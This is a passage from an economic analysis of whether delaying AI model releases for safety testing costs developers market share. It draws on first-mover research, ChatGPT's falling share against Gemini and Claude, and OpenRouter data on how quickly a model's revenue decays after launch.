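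The rest of the gap probably comes from disagreement about who was first. In the PIMS data, 52 per cent of businesses described themselves as "one of the pioneers", including several competitors in the same market. Golder and Tellis thought that many of these were "early leaders", companies that had the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. In their data, early leaders had an average share of 28 per cent, almost exactly the PIMS figure for pioneers, and only 8 per cent had failed. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the true pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war markets.

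This comparison is biased toward early leaders, because a company has to succeed to become one. A company deciding whether to wait can't know whether it will become an early leader or one of the many followers that never lead.

The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count 3M as the pioneer in copying machines, with Xerox entering nine years later. Lieberman and Montgomery disagree, because Xerox was first with a plain-paper copier.

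*Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) examined 66 statistical tests from many studies, 54 of which supported a first-mover advantage. It found little sign that leaving out failed companies had affected the results, which seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. Both could be right if followers fail about as often as pioneers do.

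Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find an advantage to entering first than tests that used profit or survival. The same was true of tests that ignored how strong the companies were to begin with, and of tests of industries that the researchers had picked individually. VanderWerf and Mahon concluded that a test with none of the weaknesses they examined would find an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

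The evidence on profit, the measure that matters most to a company, is mixed. Boulding and Christen (2003), whose work Lieberman and Montgomery summarize, found that pioneers in the PIMS data were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, which they attributed to higher costs. Because an AI developer's models may be out of date within a year, the first 12 years are the relevant ones, and the result supports moving early more than it first appears to.

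Lieberman himself has become more sceptical. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review, though he still thinks a small start-up has little choice but to pioneer a market or a niche within one.

### When technology changes quickly

In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed that the value of being first depends on how fast the technology improves and how fast the market grows. They developed the theory further in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory* (2007). The table follows Lieberman and Montgomery's account of the scheme.

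| | Market grows slowly | Market grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | "Calm waters", such as Scotch tape: a lead can last | "Market leads", such as sewing machines: a lead can last if the company can serve new customers as they arrive |
| **Technology changes fast** | "Technology leads", such as digital cameras: little advantage, even at first | "Rough waters", such as personal computers: perhaps a quick profit, but rarely a lasting lead |

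Fast market growth can bring in customers who have never bought from the pioneer, so followers can gain customers without taking them from it. Fast technical change can let followers start with a better product, and the pioneer's patents and experience may then apply to a product people no longer want.

AI models fit the "rough waters" category because competitors catch up with a new model within months and the market, tiny before late 2022, has grown enormously. On this theory, a developer that releases first is unlikely to stay ahead for long, and one that releases late should get another chance.

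A brief advantage can still be valuable. Lieberman and Montgomery note that a company in rough waters may do well by entering and leaving the market quickly, which fits Dean Ball's point about a model's first few months on sale. The scheme therefore counts against the fear that a late developer loses its customers for good, but it is much less useful for estimating the sales the developer loses while it waits.

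A pioneer's lead also depends on what customers want from the product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* (Bohlmann, Golder and Mitra, 2002) compared pioneers in 36 product categories and found that they had lower shares and failed more often where later technology was much better than early technology. In the 12 categories with data on what buyers valued, pioneers did worse where quality mattered more and better where variety did. A developer whose customers simply want the most capable model therefore has less protection than one whose customers prefer, say, its model's writing style.

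The best direct test of the scheme comes from mobile phone companies. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) followed 65 operators in 19 European markets from 1998 to 2008, a period that included the move from second-generation to third-generation (3G) networks. Being first added 1.39 percentage points to an operator's market share before 3G and 1.27 points afterwards. The effect on profitability fell much further, from 4.44 points to 1.58. Fast market growth also reduced the pioneers' advantage in market share, but did not clearly reduce their advantage in profitability.

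The effect of 1.39 points is for a single year, and it accumulates. In the statistical model, about 93 per cent of an operator's share carries over from one year to the next. An effect of 1.39 points every year would therefore build up to a lead of roughly 20 points (1.39 divided by 0.07) if it continued long enough. The estimate is imprecise. Phone customers also usually had contracts, so a lead would probably fade faster in a market where people can leave whenever they like.

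Other research mostly supports this. In *Entry Timing Strategies*, Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez (2013) report that several studies agree that rapid technological change makes an early advantage very hard to keep. Two of these three reviewers devised the scheme, so they aren't neutral judges of it. One study they cite found no first-mover advantage in security software, which is a useful comparison because that industry, like AI, changes fast.

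### Years in the research, weeks in a safety delay

In research on 46 major innovations, cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. The more recent average is still about 60 times as long as a three-week delay.

A short lead may bring a small advantage or almost none, depending on why being first helps. A few weeks should help little if a pioneer gains by having time to win customers and improve its product, but even a few days might matter if it gains simply from being the name people remember.

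Some evidence suggests that entering a market earlier gives a company a larger advantage. Huff and Robinson, in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* (1994), studied 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that a longer lead gave the pioneer a larger advantage in market share. The second company took more than two decades to catch up. Brown and Lattin, in *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage* (1994), likewise argued that a brand's advantage depends on how long it has been on the market as well as on its order of entry.

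Urban and colleagues' results fit this less well. Their model included the time between entries, but the statistically significant influences they report are order of entry, advertising and positioning. Perhaps order matters rather than the time between entries, or perhaps 82 brands were too few to detect the effect of time.

As a rough illustration, if a two-year lead adds 10 percentage points of market share and the advantage grows steadily over those two years, a three-week lead would add about 0.3 points. Nobody has tested whether the relationship holds over such short periods, and it might not. A developer could lose much more if a large customer chose its supplier for the next year during those three weeks.

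Researchers in this field have had trouble classifying such small gaps. Lieberman tried to study whether going first had helped internet companies in the 1990s, but gave up partly because he couldn't decide whether a company that entered two days after another was also a first mover. This research measures something closer to ChatGPT's head start in 2022 than to a three-week delay of a later model.

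A developer that delays its next model also differs from the typical follower in these studies, which had no product on the market before it entered. Industries that replace their products one generation at a time are a closer comparison, and the findings there are less favourable to waiting.

Samsung is the clearest example of a company that kept its lead by entering early. Once it led the market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, it deliberately entered each new generation before its rivals. It could charge high prices while it had few competitors, and it spent the profits on getting to the next generation first. Its lead within each generation was temporary, but it stayed ahead by repeating this process. A delay before every release could break that cycle for an AI developer if its rivals didn't face the same delay.

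Being first with a new generation of a product isn't enough to keep a lead. In the disk drive industry, early entry helped only companies with strong technology. Companies that make chip-printing machines did badly when they released a new generation before other companies had solved technical problems with the materials it needed. Lieberman and Montgomery conclude from this that a company should wait if the products its own must work with aren't ready, even if it gives up first place. An AI developer might face the same problem if its customers' software or its own safeguards can't yet handle a strong new model.

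A company with a well-known name may also have less need to hurry. *Move Fast and Break Things* (2023) examined how quickly companies released successive products in the US market for LED light bulbs between 2010 and 2017. Companies with more experience as pioneers benefited slightly more from releasing faster. Established companies with recognizable brands gained more market acceptance by slowing down. Light bulbs are much simpler than AI models, and these companies were choosing a pace over several years, so the finding is weak evidence of how one late release would affect OpenAI or Google.

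## Did ChatGPT's early lead last?

ChatGPT is still the most widely used AI chatbot four years after OpenAI launched it. But since early 2025 it has lost a large part of its market share, mostly to Google's Gemini and more recently to Anthropic's Claude. Four years is a long time to lead a fast-changing market, but it isn't exceptional. Golder and Tellis found that pioneers of post-war products typically led for five years.

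Before ChatGPT came out, Google and Anthropic both had capable chatbots and chose not to release them. Their experience is the closest thing to a real test of what a long delay costs in a new market.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google announced LaMDA, a model designed for open-ended conversation, in May 2021. A year later, it was fluent enough that a Google engineer publicly claimed it was sentient. Google let outsiders try it only in a restricted demonstration.

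Safety was probably not the only reason Google waited. A chatbot could harm the reputation of Google's search engine by giving wrong answers. Even if its answers were good, it could draw people away from the pages where Google sells advertising. The wait therefore wasn't purely time spent on testing.

Anthropic had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for Time magazine. Amodei decided to keep testing the model internally for safety instead of releasing it, and ChatGPT came out about three months later.

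In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company had delayed Claude by "roughly six months" because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was and didn't want to start a race. He thought the decision had "real commercial consequences" but also set the company's culture. In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

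Some evidence supports this. Claude 1 came out in March 2023, according to NDTV, and by then ChatGPT had held the public's attention for more than three months. Perrigo judged that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is plausible for a start-up that missed the beginning of an investment boom, but the article doesn't include a calculation.

Nobody can know how Claude would have done if it had been released in 2022. It would have had a head start of about three months at most, and less if OpenAI had hurried to respond. The public might have ignored it. If it had become as popular as ChatGPT did, Anthropic, with 50 employees, might have struggled to find enough computing power to serve everyone.

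Perrigo reports that the delay also gave Amodei more credibility with many people in AI safety, who saw it as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. Amodei therefore has a reason to emphasize how much Anthropic gave up, since a larger sacrifice is more impressive.

Six months may also overstate the time that testing added. Anthropic had a trained model in the summer of 2022 but may not have had a finished product. Claude's consumer app didn't launch until 11 July 2023, about four months after Claude 1, so testing probably wasn't the only reason Claude reached consumers late.

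### More users, but a smaller share

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million weekly users within a year (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). It had 700 million by July 2025 (PPC Land, *ChatGPT holds two thirds market share as Gemini and Grok gain ground*) and passed a billion in August 2026. By late September, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*), so it was more than seven months late.

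ChatGPT's share of the market fell even as it gained users. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot sites at 87.2 per cent in December 2024 and 68 per cent a year later (The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*). By 26 May 2026 its share had fallen to 52.7 per cent, from 76.4 per cent a year earlier (PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share*).

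Much of the fall in ChatGPT's share came from growth at other AI sites. Visits to AI sites averaged 9.5 billion a month in the year to May 2026, up 70 per cent on the year before, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If total visits grew by 70 per cent while ChatGPT's share fell from 76.4 to 52.7 per cent, visits to ChatGPT still rose by about 17 per cent. This estimate is rough because it combines yearly averages with shares measured at single points in time.

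The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the phone app market fell similarly, from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in early 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*).

The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on what one counts. The table compares four measures from the first half of 2026. The web figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, and the monthly users are Sensor Tower estimates reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The figures for desktop visitors and prompts (the messages people send to a chatbot) come from Comscore, an audience measurement company. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, reported the prompt figures. The desktop row gives each service's share of the combined visitors to the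 seven chatbots Comscore ranked.

| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI sites, worldwide | Spring 2026 | 53.7% | 26.7% | Nearly 8% |
| Monthly users, worldwide | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Desktop visitors, US | March 2026 | 62% | 20% | 5% |
| Prompts, US | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |

Each measure has gaps. Web figures leave out people who use only an app, and they depend on Similarweb's panel of internet users, a limitation the OECD's AI team discusses in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. ChatGPT's share fell fastest in Comscore's prompt figures, from 70 per cent in January to 50 per cent in June. But Comscore didn't disclose its panel size or a margin of error for these figures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

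A fall in ChatGPT's share of monthly users doesn't necessarily mean that it lost users. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. These numbers match the shares in the table only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which appears to be the sum of every service's users. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would then count twice, so ChatGPT's share would fall if one of its users started using Gemini as well.

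Company figures are even harder to compare. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that Gemini had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion is a weekly figure. A person who opens a chatbot once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count out of four, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than the gap between these two numbers. Google's figures are also well above outside estimates. It announced 900 million monthly users in May, when Sensor Tower estimated 662 million.

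### Who uses more than one chatbot

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey by Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), gives some idea of how loyal chatbot users are. The survey collected 388 responses in late 2025, but its main results come from a second wave of 237 people, about 170 of whom gave complete answers. The researchers recruited mostly through Reddit technology forums and through professional networks. Nearly 80 per cent of respondents used a chatbot daily, and 28 per cent were software developers, so the results describe keen users better than the general public.

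Respondents had used an average of 2.8 services in the previous six months. About 82 per cent had used two or more, and 53 per cent three or more. These figures probably overstate how many people regularly use more than one chatbot at a time, because they include people who tried a second one only once or switched from one to another during those months.

Awan and colleagues also asked people whether they had switched from a different main chatbot, and most of those who had switched had left ChatGPT. They included 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude, 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini, 5 of the 6 who had switched to Grok, 6 of the 8 who had switched to Mistral, and half of those who had switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users who answered had come from another service.

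This may not be as bad for ChatGPT as it looks, because a service that most people try first will lose the most users even if people switch at random. Seventy-two per cent of the ChatGPT users said it was their first AI chatbot.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes switching costs as negligible. That seems right for trying a second chatbot, which takes a few minutes and is often free. Changing one's main chatbot was less common, even in this group. Of 69 paying ChatGPT users asked in the survey what they would do if the price rose by a quarter, 20 per cent said they would move to a competitor and 44 per cent would keep their plan. The rest said they would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools. People don't always do what they predict in a survey, so these figures are a rough guide.

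The survey also covers paying subscribers, which the traffic estimates do not. Respondents reported 102 individual paid plans across seven services, of which 58 were for ChatGPT, 18 for Gemini and 14 for Claude. ChatGPT therefore had 57 per cent of the paid plans, compared with 38 per cent of all reported plans, including free ones. If this holds more widely, ChatGPT's lead in late 2025 was stronger among paying customers. But the sample is tiny, and the result is difficult to check because Alphabet's October results didn't include the number of paying AI subscribers.

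### Why ChatGPT stayed ahead

Being first gave ChatGPT a chance to become the chatbot people knew. In a survey, users who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 among those who had tried another chatbot first. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later products against the first one they used. The gap could also exist because people who chose another chatbot first want something ChatGPT doesn't offer, or because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had stopped using it before the survey.

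Order of entry can't fully explain market shares, because they have changed while the order has stayed the same. Gemini received about 6 per cent as many web visits as ChatGPT in December 2024, and about half as many by spring 2026.

The older research on consumer brands supports the same conclusion. In May 2026, Gemini, the second of these three services to reach consumers, had 60 per cent as many monthly users as ChatGPT, somewhat below the 71 per cent predicted from Urban and colleagues' results. Claude, the third, had 22 per cent, compared with a predicted 58 per cent, so it was much further behind than its late arrival alone would explain.

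ChatGPT's brand must have helped. Its name was "practically shorthand for generative AI" for three and a half years, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. But the brand became famous largely because ChatGPT was the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, so the effect of the brand is very hard to separate from the effect of being first. The survey doesn't help separate them, because its list of nine reasons for choosing a chatbot didn't include a familiar name.

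The quality of ChatGPT's answers explains less of its lead than one might expect. Perrigo reports that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model when Anthropic released it in March 2024. Yet Similarweb estimated that Claude's phone app had only 9 million monthly users in August 2025. In the survey, users rated Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek almost equally, at about 3.8 out of 5. ChatGPT's users gave more weight to its interface than to the quality of its answers when explaining why they adopted it, so a simple, pleasant product may have mattered more than a lead in model quality.

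Habit probably helps ChatGPT too. It has the highest proportion of monthly app users who return on a given day, according to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, and more than half of its users in the survey had used it for over 18 months. Memory of past conversations could make switching harder, since a new chatbot would have to learn about the user from scratch. But in late 2025, long-term memory was the feature respondents wished for second most often, so it probably wasn't yet keeping many of them from switching.

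Distribution, the ways a company can put a product in front of people, explains the rivals' growth better than it explains ChatGPT's lead. In 2022, OpenAI had no search engine or phone operating system through which to promote a chatbot, while Google had both.

### How Google caught up

Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. Google already owned the most popular search engine and the Android phone system, yet Gemini had only 5.4 per cent of web visits in December 2024, 21 months after Bard's launch. Its share then grew to more than a quarter by spring 2026. This suggests that being a few months late did no permanent damage, but that distribution could not easily make up for it.

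Similarweb dates the turning point to around September 2025, when Google was promoting Gemini and its AI Mode more heavily within search. This promotion could easily reach ChatGPT's users, since about 95 per cent of them also used Google (EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*). 赵, in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, infers that most Gemini users come through Android, because only a little over 100 million of its billion monthly users are on Apple's iOS. But most of the world's smartphones run Android, so many of these people might have chosen Gemini even without Google's promotion.

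The product also improved. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said people were using the Gemini app much more after Gemini 3 launched (Business Chief, *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*). Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, so it can't have started the rise that began in September, but it may have kept it going. Google had also released a popular image editor at the end of August. With so many changes in a few months, it is impossible to isolate the effect of distribution.

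Other companies' results suggest that promoting an assistant through a popular app brings people in quickly but doesn't guarantee heavy use. Meta built its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram, and by Meta's count the assistant reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, sooner than ChatGPT or Gemini. But Meta hasn't published a new total since May 2025, and a monthly count may include people who tap on the assistant once and never again. Grok, which X promotes, had 117 million monthly users in March 2026.

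Claude's growth shows that a late company can also recover without owning a popular platform. Similarweb estimated that its app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Visits to its website roughly doubled in each of two successive months in early 2026. But such gains can reverse quickly. Keys reported that Comscore's count of Claude conversations on US desktop computers fell from nearly 40 million in April 2026 to 22.3 million in June, which was still about 20 times the October 2025 figure.

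A company can recover from missing the start of the chatbot market, but Google needed about two and a half years before Gemini began to grow quickly. It could pay for that wait with profits from search. A start-up with no other product might have run out of money first, or had to sell shares cheaply to survive.

### Months in 2022 and weeks today

Anthropic's delay was potentially very expensive because it came when people were choosing their first chatbot. It also meant that Claude came out after ChatGPT, when it could have come out before. Anthropic had no older chatbot to sell in the meantime.

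A developer that holds back a later model for a few weeks is in a much better position. Its users already have accounts and habits, and they can keep using the existing model. If OpenAI delayed its next model by three weeks, about a billion people would still use ChatGPT every week. Some might try a competitor, but many of the keenest users already do. The delay would do more damage if a rival began offering something during those weeks that ChatGPT's current model couldn't do at all.

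Market-share figures are too coarse to measure the effect of such a short delay. In the year to May 2026, ChatGPT lost about two percentage points of web share a month, or about 1.4 points every three weeks, while OpenAI kept releasing new models without any special delay. If a delay reduced ChatGPT's share by a few tenths of a point, as in the rough estimate from consumer brands, the effect would be too small to distinguish from that ordinary movement.

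## How long a model earns and how fast customers switch

Many companies pay for each request their software sends to an AI model, and some can switch models in minutes. Among these buyers, a new frontier model typically loses half its share of spending within about four months of launch. Its developer's share is much steadier because the developer keeps releasing better models. Large companies with contracts and carefully tested systems probably switch more slowly, but there is far less evidence about them.

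These speeds determine a model's earning window, the period after release when it brings in most of its revenue. They therefore also determine how much a developer loses if it delays a release and its competitors don't.

### How fast a model loses its share

The best measurements come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. Customers there can switch models by changing one name in their code. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings to reconstruct the weekly use of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a single trained model that stays the same after release, so if it loses customers, it is probably because the alternatives have improved.

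OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) each version handles. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the tokens a version read and wrote by their list prices to get its weekly revenue, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its revenue share. For example, a version that reads 10 billion tokens in a week at $3 per million and writes 1 billion at $15 per million earns $45,000. If all paid versions together earn $900,000 that week, its revenue share is 5 per cent.

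The main results cover 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they came out. Zhang and colleagues measured each version's decline in revenue share from its fourth week, to give customers time to try it. The typical version's share had halved 12 weeks later, and was down by three quarters after 20 weeks and by 96 per cent after a year. The halving time stayed between 10 and 14 weeks when they changed the definition of a frontier version or the minimum time on sale.

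GPT-4o followed this pattern, rising to 18 per cent of revenue and then falling below 1 per cent within a year of its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell even more abruptly. It had over 80 per cent of revenue in early 2025, but lost three quarters of that share within a month of Anthropic releasing a newer Sonnet that February.

Developers typically keep a version on sale for 16 months, long after most customers have left. They usually announce its retirement after about 11 months, by which time it has earned 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

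These figures describe customers who find it unusually easy to switch. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want that flexibility, and its data leave out ChatGPT's own app and large companies' private contracts. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens.

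### A small share of a bigger market

A version can lose most of its market share and still earn nearly as much as before if the market grows enough. A version with 10 per cent of a market worth $1 million a week earns $100,000 a week. If its share falls to 0.8 per cent while the market grows to $12 million a week, it still earns $96,000.

Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. Zhang and colleagues could follow 28 frontier versions for that long, and the typical one earned only 8 per cent less at the end of the year than in its fourth week. The fall was 39 per cent when they defined the frontier by comparing each version only with others released in the same week.

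OpenRouter grew faster than the largest developers did, so market growth probably raised most models' revenue by less than it did on OpenRouter. If a version's market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent in the first year. The true fall may be larger, because the 28 versions exclude those that developers withdrew early.

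Dean Ball's claim that developers recoup a significant part of a model's cost in its first few months looks reasonable on these figures. If revenue fell steadily by 67 to 78 per cent over 48 weeks, the first 12 weeks would bring in 36 to 40 per cent of the total, compared with 25 per cent if revenue stayed level. Most of the revenue would still come after the first 12 weeks.

Market growth can also hide the cost of a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. A developer's revenue could keep rising during a delay and still be well below what an earlier release would have brought in.

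### Where the customers go

Zhang and colleagues measured which products gained the share that the average frontier version lost in its first year. Other developers' newer versions took 84 per cent of it. Newer versions from the same developer took 14 per cent, and price cuts hardly mattered.

This split depends on the assumption that a new version draws customers from all existing versions in proportion to their size. But a customer that already uses Claude may find it easiest to move to the next Claude. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this, the share going to the same developer rose to about a third, though rivals still took more.

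In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found a clear case of customers staying with their developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. This suggests that if Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.7 by a few weeks, many of its eventual users would have used Claude 3.5 in the meantime, and Anthropic would have kept much of the revenue.

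Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, but no comparable model lost users at the same time. Fradkin concluded that the two models had expanded the market. Delaying such a model postpones new spending, but rivals don't necessarily capture it.

Three releases are too few to show which pattern is normal. A rival's total use can also stay level while some of its customers leave, if the platform is growing fast. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available free at first, with usage limits, so its early popularity doesn't show how many people would have paid for it.

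The damage done by any one rival launch is also hard to isolate. Zhang and colleagues found that a version's revenue share fell by about 23 per cent in the four weeks after another developer released a comparable model, and by about 21 per cent in the rare months without such a release. Four leading versions they examined each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases, more than one every two weeks. A rival will therefore probably launch a competing model during a three-week delay, but would probably have done so in those weeks anyway.

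### A rule for the speed of decline

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a simple rule. A version loses share faster if customers care more about capability, or if rivals improve faster:

rate of decline = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* is the sensitivity of demand to capability, *s* is the version's market share and *g* is how much rivals' capability grows in a year. Zhang and colleagues measured capability using test results from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that evaluates models. One unit of capability is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely models differ.

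They estimated *θ* at 2.74, which means that a model one unit more capable than an otherwise similar model gets about 15 times the other model's market share. The frontier advanced by 1.03 units a year, and the average frontier version had 1.6 per cent of the market in its first year. Multiplying 2.74 by 1.03 and by the 98.4 per cent of the market that the version did not have gives a rate of decline of 2.78 a year, which leaves a version with *e*^(−2.78), or about 6 per cent, of its share after a year. Versions actually lost share to other products at a rate of 2.56 a year, which would leave about 8 per cent.

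By the same rule, a developer that starts with 27 per cent of the market and stops releasing models while its rivals continue would lose about 4 per cent of its remaining share each week. If every developer of closed models stopped improving at once, each would lose share about a quarter as fast, all of it to open models. Closed developers could therefore still lose some share under a common delay that exempts open models, as the government's 30-day review does.

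How much customers care about capability depends on what they use a model for. The table shows the time a frontier version took to lose half its share of the tokens in each use, and the time the rule predicts.

| Use | Part of all classified tokens | Weeks to lose half | Weeks predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 | 12 |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 | 17 |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 | 18 |
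| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 | 18 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 15 |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 22 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 | 22 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 63 |

The rule is about right on average across the twelve uses that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it can be far off for a single use. It fails most clearly for translation, where model versions were still gaining users for most of their first year. The average version in use for translation was 25 weeks old, compared with 9 weeks for programming.

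A delay should therefore cost a developer most if it sells mainly to programmers, and much less if its customers want a good translator or a familiar role-play character. Anthropic has more at stake than most developers, since its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both coding apps that Fradkin examined.

Even programmers take a little time to move, because they have to try the new model on their own work and adjust their software to it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that when a better alternative appears, a version takes about three weeks to lose a third of the share it will eventually lose, and five and a half weeks to lose half. Fradkin likewise found that use of a new model jumped at first and settled within a few weeks. If a developer releases its model three weeks after a rival, many customers may therefore not have switched to the rival yet.

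Some apps switch models faster. Zhang and colleagues collected usage pages for 277 apps and found that a new frontier version typically entered an app's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. Its share within the app peaked after about four weeks, or three in coding apps.

### A race with many releases

In Qi's race, each firm releases only once. Zhang and colleagues built a model in which two developers compete for years. The best available technology improves steadily, and each month a developer either releases a version that uses it or keeps selling its old one. Each release has a fixed cost, which includes safety work and preparing to serve customers. Buyers in the model respond to capability as strongly as buyers on OpenRouter did.

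Each developer plans its releases around the other's, and the two never release in the same month. If a release costs 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, one or two months after its rival, and the lead changes 8 to 12 times. If a release costs 4 to 6 per cent, each releases little more than once a year, and the lead changes two or three times. Zhang and colleagues found no stable pattern for costs between 1 and 3 per cent.

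The developers take turns because being clearly ahead is very profitable. If three developers are equally good, each has 27 per cent of the market and open models take the rest. A developer that moves 0.3 units ahead of the others gets 46 per cent, and one that falls 0.3 units behind gets 14 per cent. A gap of 0.3 units is about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. A developer earns less by matching a rival that has just released a model than by waiting a little and overtaking it.

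In the economic model, developers routinely come second for a month or two without lasting harm. But the model may understate how hard it is to recover. It assumes that a developer that falls behind can always return to the frontier by paying for one release, so a late AI model never slows work on its successors. It also treats testing as a financial cost, although the main worry about a delay is lost time. It does suggest that more expensive testing would lead developers to release less often, with a bigger improvement each time.

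### Most users leave, but some stay

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a report by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, measures whether the same customers stay with a model, which revenue shares don't show. It groups users by the month in which they first tried a model and counts how many came back in later months. Most users left quickly, but about 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using that model in the fifth month. Later groups stayed in much smaller numbers.

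Aubakirova and colleagues explain this with an analogy to Cinderella's glass slipper. Some customers have a problem that no existing model can solve, and they try each new model until one works. Once they have built their software around that model, they see little reason to switch. If this is right, a delay could do lasting damage when a new model can do something no other model can, because a rival might solve the problem first and keep those customers.

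The evidence for this explanation is weak. Aubakirova and colleagues couldn't read what users asked, so they don't know whether these customers had an unsolved problem or whether the model solved it. People who try a model in its first month may be more committed users. Borri and colleagues found some support for this in data on individual OpenRouter accounts. Among experienced users who tried a new model, 6.9 per cent were active on it in the twelfth week, compared with 4.4 per cent of less experienced users.

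A company that moves nine tenths of its work to a rival still counts as a returning user if it sends the old model an occasional request. This may be why 40 per cent of an early group of users can remain even though a typical version of a frontier model loses most of its revenue share within five months.

Other models fit the theory less well. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal early group. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that users never saw either as a frontier model for valuable work. This makes the theory hard to disprove, since any model without loyal users can be explained the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter, so a model can succeed without loyal early users. Some DeepSeek users left and came back two or three months after they first started using it, apparently after trying alternatives. A developer with a late model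 could hope that its users will also return.

Customers are somewhat more loyal to a developer than to a single model. Borri and colleagues followed new accounts at five leading developers for twelve weeks. In the twelfth week, 12.8 per cent of Anthropic's new accounts were still active on one of its models, the highest figure, and 6.4 per cent of Meta's. For single closed models, the figure was 5.4 per cent. DeepSeek kept the most accounts for the first five weeks, and Anthropic did from the sixth week on.

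These percentages are far below 40 per cent partly because they count activity in a single week and average over every group of new users, not just the most loyal. They don't mean that Anthropic loses 87 per cent of its revenue every twelve weeks, since many of the accounts that disappear probably belonged to people who tried a model once and spent almost nothing.

Many customers don't have to leave one developer to try another. In Borri and colleagues' data, the average account had used more than five models, and 70 per cent of accounts had used models from at least two developers. Fradkin found the same pattern in four popular apps, including the coding apps Cline and Roo Code. But those apps seem to be unusual. In April 2026, only 35.8 per cent of all apps on OpenRouter used two or more models. An app that sends all its requests to one model is worth more to the developer that wins it,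 though the app's owner can still switch later.

### Large companies and tested systems

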